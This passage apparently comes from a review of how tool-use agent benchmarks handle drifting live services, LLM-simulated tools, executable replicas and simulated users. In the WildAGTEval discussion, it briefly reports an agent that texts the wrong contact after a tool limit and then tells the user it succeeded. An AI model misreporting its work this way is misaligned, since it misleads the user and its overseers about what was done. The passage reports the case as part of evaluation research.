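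For locally installed servers, benchmark makers usually fix, or pin, the version number. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by sending the same requests to 16 published servers 11 times over 11 weeks. Seven of the 59 tools stopped matching their recorded responses even though their version numbers hadn't changed. Three of the seven changed after the team reinstalled the same versions.

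*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 37.5% of the local servers in its sample didn't start, though a single test can't show whether they ever had.

Even a low rate of drift affects many tasks when each task needs several tools. If 5% of tools break in a year, independently of one another, about 19% of tasks that need four tools will have at least one broken tool.

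### How LiveMCPBench chose its tools

Mo and colleagues started with 5,588 server configurations from an online marketplace and removed every server that required an access key. They then sorted the rest by function and excluded poor implementations by hand, which left 70 servers. Because none of these servers requires a key, testers don't need dozens of accounts, and expired keys can't cause failures.

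Mo and colleagues say that most MCP servers need a key or a connection to another company's service. A benchmark that excludes these servers leaves out much of what agents use at work, such as private email accounts and customer databases.

Mo and colleagues wanted the tasks to depend on current information, so they confirmed that the remaining tools for weather, news and stock prices fetch it. Their scoring allows for answers that change. In one task, the agent must summarize current trends on a reading app and save a PDF report with a word cloud. The key points list these requirements without naming any books, so they remain valid when the trends change.

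However, the task would become impossible if the reading app's service closed. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address long-term versioning and maintenance. Gradual drift would also be hard to detect from the benchmark's results, because scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% when Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same configuration 23 times.

### How models cope with changed tools

Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the code of 123 MCP servers in up to five rounds, imitating changes they had seen in real updates. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks on the original and changed servers, and an LLM judge graded them from 1 to 10 on how well they completed each task.

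After five rounds, GPT-5.4's average fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 7.15 to 6.77, which moved it from third place to first. Adding tools lowered scores the most, while removing them had little effect.

Liu and colleagues also tested three models on 50 real older versions of the servers and say that the results confirm the harm from updates. But GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the older ones, so the newer versions were easier for it. If the team wrote the tasks for the current servers, any other version, whether older or artificially changed, would suit the tasks less well, which may explain the results of both experiments.

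Chattopadhyay and colleagues found a similar pattern in single calls. They renamed parameters, added outdated examples to descriptions and included extra tools with similar purposes. After these changes, Qwen3.5-9B scored 58.0% on 200 BFCL tasks, failing 45 that it had previously solved. In separate tests on another benchmark, the extra tools caused most of the drop in performance.

All 45 failures were invalid or incomplete calls, so software could detect them without access to the right answer. When a program reported the errors to the model and let it try again, the model corrected 33 of them. Some of the apparent loss of ability therefore depends on whether the harness allows a second attempt.

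In *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a system called ProEvolve creates linked versions of an online shop. It adds features to the original shop, then adds shortcuts between existing data, and finally removes some tools. Four of five models did worse after the removals than in the original shop. GPT-5's success rate fell from 56% to 45%, and its average number of tool calls rose from 8.1 to 20.6, partly because it kept calling tools that no longer existed.

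Giving models a record of their work in an earlier version usually reduced the number of calls but didn't improve the success rate, and often lowered it. But ProEvolve generates new tasks for each version, so some of the differences between versions may come from the tasks.

### Frozen or live environments

The argument for freezing tools is that researchers compare models tested months apart, and the comparison is fair only if all the models get the same tasks. Live services can change the tasks between tests, so Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on resources that keep changing, such as websites.

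This argument's weakest assumption is that the tests happen at different times. If someone runs every model on the same day, the live service is nearly the same for all of them. But a leaderboard that adds new models for years can't avoid the problem without rerunning the old ones. *MultiVerse* (2026) points out that pinning the server software isn't enough for MCP-Atlas.

The case for live tools is that deployed agents encounter rate limits, temporary errors and changed interfaces, and that handling these problems is part of using tools well. Bandi and colleagues argue that simulated environments leave such problems out and so measure only part of an agent's ability to use tools. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument about tool updates.

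Coping with change seems to be a distinct part of tool-use ability, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same on the original servers but not on the changed ones. A frozen environment can still include change. Benchmark makers can program a frozen tool to return a rate-limit error on the third call, or they can give every model the same series of tool versions, as MCPEvol-Bench and ProEvolve do.

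Uncontrolled drift is also a poor test of adaptability. A model tested in March and another tested in June may face different changes, so their scores don't show which one adapts better. If the only service that can answer a request has closed, no model can complete the task, and the task is no longer valid.

Live tests still have an advantage because designed changes may not resemble real ones. Liu and colleagues compared code edits and found that their artificial updates were about as similar to real updates as real updates were to one another, but this doesn't show that the two kinds are equally hard for an agent. Using real older versions would be better, but many no longer run because the services and software they depend on have changed.

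Kamiński and colleagues score models on recorded tool responses and periodically rerun the reference solutions on the live servers to find tasks that no longer work. Maintainers can replace or re-record those tasks, but they then need to retest older models on the new version.

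## Tools whose responses a language model writes

A benchmark can also avoid drift by never running a tool. In BFCL's AST tasks, for instance, the run ends once the model has written its call. A service outage therefore cannot affect the result, but the model never receives a response to its call.

### What a call-only test leaves out

A real tool gives an agent feedback, whereas a call-only test gives it no chance to correct its first attempt. If a real tool rejects "5 June", the error message may give the required format, 2026-06-05, and a competent agent then corrects the call. A search may return only the first 20 of 60 results, so the agent has to request the next page. A call can also have side effects that the agent may need to account for in its next step, such as a cancellation using up a voucher.

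In the previous section's interface-drift experiment, Qwen3.5-9B corrected most of its failed calls after a program reported the errors. *Gecko* (2026) describes a system that checks the arguments in a model's tool call, has a second model write a plausible tool response, and estimates how the call changed the task's state. Models scored higher on BFCL V3 and τ²-bench when they could use this feedback to revise their calls.

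A score based only on tool calls may therefore be too low for an agent that recovers well from mistakes and too high for one that writes good first calls but misreads the results.

### The StableToolBench simulator

An LLM can simulate a tool's responses when the real service is unavailable. StableToolBench's simulator uses the API's documentation and up to five recorded calls from a cache, which show details that documentation often omits, such as how the service nests its data. If the cache has no calls to that API, the simulator has only the documentation.

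A StableToolBench score can depend on the date of the run, because the benchmark tries the cache and then the real API before it uses the simulator. When an agent requests a weather forecast that isn't in the cache, it gets a real forecast if the weather service is working that day and an invented one if the service has closed.

The order in which people test models can also matter. The system saves each new response, so the first agent to make a call determines what later agents with the same cache will receive for that call, including any mistake the simulator made. Two laboratories that start with the same cache will gradually end up with different ones. To repeat a run exactly, a tester would need the starting cache, the responses added during the run, and the same simulator.

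Guo and colleagues tested the simulator's realism by showing three annotators real and simulated responses from 70 APIs and asking which looked more like a real API response. The annotators often couldn't decide, and when they did, they chose the simulated response more often than the real one. In a separate check of 50 simulated responses, one person judged 90% to be reasonable given the API's documentation, 6% unreasonable and 4% unclear.

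These tests measure plausibility, which Guo and colleagues consider sufficient. They argue that a simulated weather service needs to return a reasonable temperature rather than the true one. That works if the agent only has to report the temperature, but not if a hotel search returns one price and the booking tool then charges another, even if both prices are reasonable.

They also varied the simulator's version and its temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Across four configurations, the pass rate of each of eight combinations of model and method varied by 1.3 to 4.1 points. This changed the order of two combinations with close scores, GPT-4 and a later GPT-3.5, both with depth-first search. If the cache was on, as it normally is, most responses probably came from it, so the test is weak evidence of how much scores would vary if the simulator wrote every response.

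### Training a simulator on real responses

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, trained a small model to imitate real services. They had a language model invent realistic situations for each API and write matching requests, then sent these requests to the live services and recorded the responses. They removed most failed calls but kept about 10,000 with missing or invalid parameters so that the simulator would learn when to refuse a request.

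The simulator MirrorAPI is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on 95,272 request-response pairs from 7,437 APIs. Some of the pairs are real, and GPT-4o generated others modeled on them. For 44,440 of the pairs, o1-preview wrote an explanation of how the API might have produced its response.

The table shows how closely simulated responses matched real ones, measured by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that depends on how many short word sequences two texts share. It lists successful and failed calls to new APIs separately, and its last column gives the range of scores for three groups of APIs that MirrorAPI had seen in training.

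| Simulator | New APIs, successful calls | New APIs, failed calls | Familiar APIs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MirrorAPI | 35.6 | 89.9 | 74.2–86.3 |
| o1-preview, prompted | 19.2 | 8.4 | 12.1–15.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 13.4 | 10.7 | 10.0–14.8 |

MirrorAPI's advantage is largest on failed calls, probably because many services on the same marketplace have similar error messages. It is smallest on successful calls to new APIs, where the simulator has to produce information it has never seen. BLEU is also a rough measure of simulated responses, because a response with one wrong price would score almost 100 even though that price might determine whether the agent books the right hotel.

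Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how well each response fit the documentation and the request, on a scale from 1 to 10. On successful calls to new APIs, o1-preview scored 7.67 and MirrorAPI 6.86, even though MirrorAPI's responses were closer to the real ones. A judge model given only the documentation can therefore assign a higher score to a response that the real service would never return.

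In the most relevant test, three models, each with two methods, attempted 158 new tasks with real tools, with tools simulated by GPT-4o, and with tools simulated by MirrorAPI. Pass rates with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real tools, but pass rates with GPT-4o's simulation were considerably lower. The test excluded tasks on which the real tools failed, so the result applies only to services that are working normally.

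For use in StableToolBench, the team trained MirrorAPI further on that benchmark's stored responses. This raised its BLEU score from 27.1 to 84.9 on 200 held-out calls. The low initial score suggests that a general simulator may need training on a benchmark's own tools before it can replace them.

Depth-first search also lost most of its benefit with the new simulator. In the original StableToolBench, it raised ToolLLaMA's average pass rate from 33.9% to 46.6%. With the new simulator, it raised the rate only from 22.8% to 22.9%. Guo and colleagues think retrying was less useful because fewer tools failed. The evaluator had also changed, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a simulator whose tools rarely fail may not show how well an agent recovers from failures.

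### Measuring simulation fidelity

Simulation fidelity is how closely a simulated tool matches the real one in its replies and in its changes to the environment's data. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured both by comparing models' predictions with the results of running real code.

Each of the 400 test items contains the data before a call, the call and the tool's code. The items come from 167 coded environments, such as a fund manager's records or a login system. In 100 items the data shouldn't change, and in the other 300 the call makes between one and twelve changes. The model must predict the tool's reply and list every change to the data. Feedback Match requires the predicted reply to be identical to the real one. Config Match requires the data after the predicted changes to be identical to the data after the real call.

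| Model | Correct data, no change due | Correct data, change due | Correct reply, change due |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 23.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 22.7% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 22.7% | 72.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 22.7% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 21.3% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 10.0% | 68.7% |

All seven models did well when a call changed nothing. They predicted the correct data in 36% to 72% of cases when a call made one change, and in at most 4% when it made five. Accuracy recovered somewhat at seven changes because several of those calls repeat one simple change, such as blocking seven consecutive dates in a calendar. Letting the models reason before answering barely helped.

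Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 have low reply scores mostly because they often gave the right message without the structure around it. A correct reply with wrong data is a more serious error for a benchmark, because an agent would see nothing unusual until a later call depended on that data. Among the failures with three or more changes, four of the models made this error in at least half the cases.

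Config Match is very strict, however. For example, one call that verifies a login code changes five fields, including the verification time. Qwen3.5 identified all five, but its time was off by about 34 seconds, so its answer counted as wrong. About a quarter of the failures with three or more changes, depending on the model, involved a value like this, which exists only when the code runs. Many such errors would not affect an agent.

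Language models that simulate tools sometimes reject valid calls. In one item, the agent submitted three valid wildlife observations. DeepSeek, simulating the tool, rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Three other models rejected valid latitudes such as 38.75. In another item, DeepSeek refused to complete a task because it was "already completed", although the data in its prompt listed the task as in progress.

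Liu and colleagues gave the models the tools' code, whereas StableToolBench's simulator has only documentation and examples. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a simulation based on documentation alone works for Lark, a workplace messaging and calendar service. They took 50 recorded calls, half of which had succeeded, and checked whether the simulation correctly accepted or rejected each one. It was right 58% of the time, rejecting 13 of the 25 valid calls and accepting 8 of the 25 invalid ones. A coded simulation built from recorded calls was right 94% of the time.

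### Consistency over several calls

EnvSimBench supplies the correct data before every call, so an error on one item can't affect the next. An ordinary LLM-simulated tool has to work out the current data from the conversation, which includes any mistakes it made earlier. Even if it matched the best result above and handled 72% of single changes correctly, it would get three in a row right only about 37% of the time, assuming independent errors.

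*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) compared ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, with a simulation of the game by a prompted language model. An agent succeeded in 93% of tasks in the real game and 97% in the simulation. But when the researchers replayed the actions from the simulation in the real game, only 3% of the attempts succeeded. A simulator can make up an object or allow an impossible move, and its later responses can stay consistent with that error for the rest of the task.

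Simulators trained on an environment do much better. *From Word to World* (2025) reports 91% to 96% consistency between simulated and real results in three structured text worlds. Consistency was 56% in an open-ended setting, but rose to almost 100% when the simulation started from real search results. Another approach is to store the task's current state separately, as in *SynthTools* (2025), where the simulator reads this record before it writes a response.

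### A full flight and a forgotten cancellation

To see how these errors affect a score, suppose a language model simulates the airline tools in the τ-bench task described at the start. The passenger wants to cancel reservation JK9O19 and book a flight to San Francisco. An LLM judge grades the conversation because there is no real database to compare with a target.

Two agents, A and B, each cancel a reservation, and the language model simulating the tools confirms both cancellations. Agent B then books a flight with no free seats. A coded tool could check the seats and return an error, but the simulator writes a booking confirmation. The judge passes B because both the cancellation and the booking were confirmed.

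Agent A books a flight with available seats, then looks up the passenger's reservations to check its work. The simulator has failed to keep a record of an earlier cancellation and lists the cancelled reservation, JK9O19, as active. A tells the passenger that the cancellation didn't go through and transfers the case to a human. The judge fails A, although A made no mistakes.

Suppose there are 100 such tasks. With accurate tools, A completes all of them, while B books a full flight in 20 and scores 80%. If the simulator accepts every booking, both score 100%. If it also loses the cancellation in 10 of A's tasks, A's checking lowers its score to 90%. B never checks, so it still scores 100% and now ranks above A.

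### When simulation errors change a ranking

Mo and colleagues criticize older benchmarks for relying on simulated or unstable APIs, which they say makes the tasks less realistic and reliable. However, rankings from simulated tools are invalid only if the simulated responses differ from real ones, the differences change verdicts, and the changes affect some agents more than others.

EnvSimBench and MCP-Persona leave little doubt that the responses differ. The lower scores with GPT-4o's simulated tools show that the differences can change verdicts. Whether they affect agents unequally is less certain. If s is an agent's success rate with real tools and l is the number of points it loses in the simulation, agent A stays ahead of agent B when

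s_A − s_B > l_A − l_B.

Errors change the gap between two agents' scores only when they affect those scores by different amounts. In the airline example, A led B by 20 points with accurate tools. In the simulation, A's score fell by 10 points and B's rose by 20, which put B ahead by 10.

*OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from simulated tools. It has 382 tasks from 100 kinds of professional work, such as emergency triage and train dispatch. A language model simulates the whole environment from a description of its rules, tools and starting data. The paper tests eight agents with three simulators.

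| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus simulator | GPT-5.2 simulator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 74.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 68.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 66.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9% | 61.8% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 65.2% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 52.4% | 23.0% |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 64.1% | 23.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 25.4% |

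The eight agents form 28 pairs, and 24 of them rank in the same order with the Gemini and Qwen simulators. Hu and colleagues attribute the other four disagreements to small gaps between mid-ranked models. That explanation doesn't quite fit one of the four pairs, Kimi and MiniMax, which are ten points apart with the Gemini simulator, where MiniMax ranks last.

Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.2 as the simulator cut the average score from 67.9% to 29.3%, but 21 of the 28 pairs kept their order, one was tied and six were reversed. Absolute scores from a simulator are therefore much less dependable than the broad ranking.

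Hu and colleagues describe three tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 passed with the Gemini simulator but failed with the GPT-5.2 simulator. In one, the agent had to move a patient into a hospital room that another patient had just left. The GPT-5.2 simulator invented two more empty rooms, and the agent used one of them. In another, the simulator left the only suitable database specialist off a staff list, so the agent assigned a manager instead.

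The third case is less clear. GPT-5.2, which was simulating the tool, rejected a return because the 30-day return period had ended. Hu and colleagues call this an invented rule, but the order details listed the 30-day period and a delivery date in 2023, and GPT-5.2 assumed the year was 2026. The rejection was reasonable, though it made the task impossible.

The comparison favors Gemini because Hu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to create the tasks and check that they were solvable, so a task may depend on how Gemini interprets its description. The simulators' responses also can't be compared with those of a real hospital or shop. Agreement between two simulators makes a ranking more credible, but both could make the same mistakes.

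### Does a simulator favor models like itself?

A simulator could favor models from its own family if they share habits, such as writing dates in the same format or expecting the same fields in a response. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) compared which tools pairs of models used on tasks they both solved, and found that models from the same company behave more alike. Of the 24 models that shared a company with at least one other model in the study, 14 (58%) most closely matched one from the same company, compared with about 11% expected by chance.

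Agents don't necessarily score better when a related model simulates the tools. In OccuBench, Qwen 3.5 Plus ranked fourth with the Gemini simulator but sixth with itself as the simulator. When GPT-5.2 was the simulator, GPT-5.2 as an agent kept 53% of the score it had with Gemini, while the other agents kept between 36% and 47%. It may have benefited from being paired with itself, or it may cope better with confusing tools, since it ranked first with all three simulators.

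Studies in which a model simulates a person instead of a tool also disagree about how much the choice of model affects the results. *EIBench* (2026), a test of emotional conversations, found that two simulators each gave their own model a higher score. When those models were excluded, the two simulators' rankings closely matched (correlation 0.93). *GAUGE* (2026) reports that a ranking of 25 customer service agents hardly changed when a model from another company played the user. But its method often couldn't separate strong agents with similar scores, which are the ones developers most often need to choose between.

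Benchmark makers can reduce the risk of favoring related models by using simulators from at least two companies and checking whether each agent scores unusually well with the simulator from its own company. Large gaps between agents are fairly safe to report if they appear with every simulator. Agents whose order changes with the simulator are better treated as tied.

### The case for simulated tools

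The strongest reason to simulate tools is that it lets a benchmark cover more kinds of work. Hospitals, customs offices and power plants don't offer public test systems, and a mistake in a live system could be irreversible. Hu and colleagues can add a new kind of work by writing a description instead of building software.

Privacy is another reason to simulate tools. Wang and colleagues point out that testing agents on Slack or Instagram requires accounts, permissions and often private messages, which researchers can't share. Simulated tools can use invented people, and an agent that sends a message to the wrong person does no harm.

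Simulated tools are also available whenever the model behind them is. This protects a benchmark from closed services, but it doesn't guarantee the same response twice. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) addresses this by recording calls and responses for each task. The simulator in *Firefly* (2026) returns a recorded response if the agent's call means the same as a recorded one, and an error if it doesn't. As a result, 78.9% of the responses were exact copies of real ones. However, a valid call that nobody has recorded gets an error, as in DynamicMCPBench.

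Makers of simulated tools can also introduce faults deliberately, which is difficult with a live service. Hu and colleagues tested nine agents this way. Visible errors such as timeouts lowered the average success rate from 67.5% to 62.6%. Responses that silently left out data lowered it to 53.4%, because the agents often didn't notice the omission. These faults were temporary, so an agent could recover by repeating the call. But when the GPT-5.2 simulator mistakenly left the database specialist off the staff list, repeating the request might not have restored the name.

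Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulators reproduce the logic of a job better than its data. The simulators can test whether an agent checks for drug interactions before approving a prescription, but not whether it handles the exact values in a real drug database. The researchers recommend additional tests in real environments for work that depends on exact figures.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a robotics method that adds many simulated trials to a few trials run both in simulation and on a real robot. The paired trials show how well the simulation predicts real results. If it predicts them poorly, the extra simulated trials don't make the estimate of real performance more precise. Makers of tool-use benchmarks could do the same by running a sample of tasks with both simulated and real tools, at least where a test account exists.

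## Executable replicas and simulated users

In the airline example above, the language model simulating the tools failed to account for its earlier cancellation of a reservation. An executable replica would avoid this mistake because its cancellation function changes the database record that later lookups read. Its error messages are also reproducible. In τ-bench, using a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile always produces the same error message, so anyone investigating a failed run can restore the starting data, repeat the calls and get the same responses.

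However, a replica is only as realistic as the rules its makers wrote. τ-bench's online shop lets a customer cancel or modify a pending order only once, a limit that Yao and colleagues say simplifies the tools and tasks. A real shop might allow three changes, or none once packing begins, and rerunning the benchmark would not reveal the difference.

### Building a replica by hand

τ-bench's shop has 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools. Yao and colleagues first designed the database, functions and policy by hand. GPT-4 then wrote code to generate the records, and the team fixed its bugs. For each task, they wrote an instruction for the simulated customer, ran an agent and revised the instruction until it seemed to allow only one outcome. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the ones it rarely passed. Even this effort didn't catch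 the wrong reference answers described earlier.

WildAGTEval, the benchmark in *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), is a larger replica. It has 86 working functions in seven areas, including device control and information retrieval. The documentation for these functions takes up about 34,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of the agent's input. A language model combined small, checked goals, such as watching a movie, into 300 conversations that require 3,525 function calls in total.

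### What replicas leave out

A function on the tester's own computer usually needs no access key, responds at once and has no daily quota. Its data are often tidy because a program generated them. *Beyond Perfect APIs* lists eight complications of real services and finds only one in τ-bench, the requirement that some calls come before others. This is slightly harsh, since τ-bench also has a small formatting rule that order numbers must begin with a # sign.

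WildAGTEval measured the effect of such complications by comparing models' calls to its functions with and without them. Each model received a correct history up to the call being tested, so earlier mistakes couldn't affect the result. The table gives the average accuracy of ten models.

| Complication | Example | Without | With |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Unusual formats | A parcel number must be "UPS-16", not "16" | 66.3% | 58.5% |
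| Similar functions | One lists the user's devices, another a warehouse's stock | 48.0% | 43.4% |
| Extra notices | A success message also suggests other functions | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Irrelevant data | Search results include sponsored recipes | 59.8% | 47.0% |

Average accuracy fell from 61.9% to 55.2%. *Beyond Perfect APIs* reports this as a 12.0% loss and the loss from irrelevant data as 27.3%, but it seems to have divided each drop by the lower score. Relative to the original scores, the losses are about 11% and 21%.

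Some of the mistakes would matter to a real user. In one conversation, the agent correctly lists eight recipes without the sponsored ones, but when the user asks for the fifth and seventh, it opens two sponsored recipes. In another, the user wants to text the last person who messaged them. The message tool responds that it can retrieve only recent history. Instead of requesting fewer messages, the agent texts the first person in the user's contacts and reports success.

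These losses don't measure how much replicas inflate scores in general. A language model judged which complications were plausible for each function, and nobody measured how often they occur in real services. The experiment also didn't test the effects of logins or slow responses.

### Building simulated tools from real responses

Wang and colleagues based the simulated tools in MCP-Persona on the behavior of real services. The benchmark has 173 tasks across 12 personal applications, including Lark, Slack and Instagram.

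The team set up test accounts and wrote valid calls for each tool. A language model then made invalid versions, for instance by leaving out a required field, exceeding a numerical limit or combining contradictory values. The team sent all these calls to the live services and recorded the responses. For each tool, they had a language model write a Python function that reproduced the recorded behavior. The functions share a data file arranged as a tree, in which a user has calendars and a calendar has events, so an event the agent creates is still there when the agent looks again.

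A replica can be compared fairly with the real service only if both start with the same data. Otherwise, the replica might reject a valid call only because it lacks the calendar the call refers to. Wang and colleagues worked out what data must have existed before each recorded call, loaded them into the replica and repeated the call. An LLM judge then decided from each response whether the tool had completed its task. Checking only the status field would have been unreliable, because a real service can return a success status and an error code in the same response.

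In the previous section's test of 50 Lark calls, the coded tools accepted 23 of the 25 valid calls and rejected 24 of the 25 invalid ones. Their responses were also much closer in wording to the originals, with a BLEU score of 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.23 for the simulation based on documentation alone.

With so few calls, this 94% agreement is compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 98%. All the calls also went to the 14 tools of one service. It is unclear from the description of the test whether these calls were kept separate from the ones used to write the code. If they overlapped, the code may have been reproducing examples it was based on. Because the team restored the data before every call, the test also can't show whether small errors build up over a long task.

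### Converting MCP servers into Python

If a server's source code is public, a language model can translate it directly. Shi, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) to produce training data rather than a benchmark. They collected 1,174 repositories of MCP servers with 14,395 tools. For each tool, a model wrote a Python version and unit tests, short programs that check whether a function returns the expected result.

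At first, the model had to reproduce everything the original tool did. If its version failed the tests, it could simplify the internal logic but had to keep the same inputs and outputs. The team discarded tools that kept failing, as well as servers with fewer than three tools or with only easy tools. This left 9,488 tools, of which 4,157 (44%) were simplified.

Experts reviewed 100 of the simplified tools and found that 94% kept their core function. At that rate, about 250 of all the simplified tools lost it. The simplified tools' average difficulty also fell from 3.1 to 2.3 on a five-point scale, while the other tools' barely changed, though Shi and colleagues argue that the simplifications did no real harm.

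The unit tests are weak evidence of realism, because a model that misunderstands a tool can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. Many MCP servers also depend on an outside service whose rules aren't in the server's code, so the model has to invent them. A comparison with live servers could catch both problems, but Shi and colleagues don't report one. They do show that training on the converted tools improves benchmark scores. For instance, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way scored 46.5% on τ²-bench's retail tasks, compared with 38.6% for the official version. This suggests the tools are useful for training, although τ²-bench is itself a replica.

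### How a simulated user works

The language model that plays the customer in τ-bench receives the customer's identity, request and preferences, and the conversation so far, but not the agent's tool calls. It ends the run by writing a stop marker. Newer versions of the benchmark instruct this model to give specific information only after the agent asks for it.

The simulator can break these instructions by volunteering details early, inventing facts, giving up or accepting an outcome it should refuse. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) describes a telecom run in which the simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode.

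### How often simulated users make mistakes

Estimates of simulated-user error range from about 1% to more than 60%, partly because researchers count different things. Yao and colleagues read failed airline runs from four versions of their simulator and blamed the simulated customer for at most 4% of the failures. They couldn't have found mistakes that made a task easier, because they didn't read the successful runs.

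For τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues had two annotators review whole conversations. The simulator made mistakes in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail and 16% of telecom. Mistakes serious enough to prevent success occurred in 13%, 12% and 6%, though a table caption in the same paper reports no serious ones in telecom. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which tests agents that have to search documents, found serious mistakes in only 4 of 194 conversations. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same type, used an LLM judge to choose its simulator. With one of the agents tested, the chosen simulator made mistakes in 62.8% of conversations and serious ones in 23.9%.

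*AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports errors in 1.3% of individual replies (4 of 312). If errors were independent, about 12% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one. Better instructions can prevent some errors. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), the simulator broke the rules of the interaction in 4 of 50 tasks, and in none after the makers specified the order of the customer's actions.

Simulator mistakes are also common in successful runs. *ARGUS* (2026) found that the simulator broke its instructions in 48.1% to 60.6% of successful runs with existing methods and 33.6% with the paper's own method. The simulator often revealed key information too early or gave in when the agent struggled.

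### Changing only the simulated user

Jain and Sandhu tested GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with seven models playing the customer. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote several criteria for each task, based on the customer's instructions, and checked whether the simulator had met them all. The figures below are averages over four domains.

| Simulated user | Agent's success rate | Simulator met all criteria |
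|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 26B | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4% | 59.9% |

The same agent scored up to 15.2 points higher or lower depending on the simulator. In retail, its score ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%, a gap too wide to be due to chance, even with one run per task.

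An agent can have a high success rate even when the simulated user breaks its instructions. The agent did almost as well when Qwen3.6-35B simulated the user as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, although Qwen broke its instructions much more often. The most common mistake, giving information too early, changed the agent's success rate by only about four percentage points on average. But in successful runs, the agent made about one fewer tool call when this happened, so it got full credit for gathering less information.

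The simulators may have made more mistakes than the table shows. In 54 telecom runs, the simulated customer failed to take a required action, yet 23 of these runs met every criterion.

Other benchmarks depend less on the choice of simulator. In AppWorld-UL, GPT-5.5's scores with different simulators had a standard deviation of only 1.4 to 2.2 points. The agent seems to contact the user mainly when a task is unclear or impossible, so the simulator has fewer chances to affect the result. *BizAgentBench* also reports a small spread.

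### Simulated users compared with people

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer across all 165 original τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time, with most of the general-purpose models that the team tested as simulators.

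People wrote short messages and gave details a few at a time. They used three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. One participant returning an air purifier identified himself only as "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o wrote full, polite sentences and took three. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" for agents.

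*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a more mixed pattern. The study ran retail tasks five times each with a simulated user and selected 18 of them, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. This selection fixed the average simulated success rate at 50%. With US participants, the GPT-4o agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

The differences were larger for some groups of tasks. Tasks that had failed all five runs in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Some of this gap is probably due to chance, because tasks chosen for failing every run would tend to do better in any new set of runs. Chance is a less likely explanation for the tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation but only 39.0% of the time with people.

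The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4% of conversations) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). A benchmark with one standard simulated customer can't measure this gap.

However, paid participants aren't real customers either. They learn a stranger's order and preferences from a page of instructions, which they may misread. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the customer for 62.2% of the first group and 40.0% of the second. Real customers know what they want, so they might make fewer such mistakes, but they might also be less patient.

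The 40.0% is also ten times the highest share Yao and colleagues found in the airline tasks. The studies used different tasks and simulators, but the size of the gap suggests that they also assigned blame differently.

Making a simulator sound more human doesn't necessarily make its results more accurate. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its turns, about twice as often as people did. The agent's success rates also moved further from its success rates with real people. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) likewise found that the most human-sounding simulators weren't always the best at reproducing the agent's successes and failures. They report that their own method, which bases the simulated customer's behavior on recorded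 conversations, reproduces these outcomes better.

### Which claims a replica supports

A replica is useful for comparing agents under fixed rules. If every agent gets the same data, tools and simulator, and the testers run each task several times, a clear lead shows that one agent handles those conditions better. The simulator's exact model and instructions are part of those conditions, so scores with different simulators aren't comparable.

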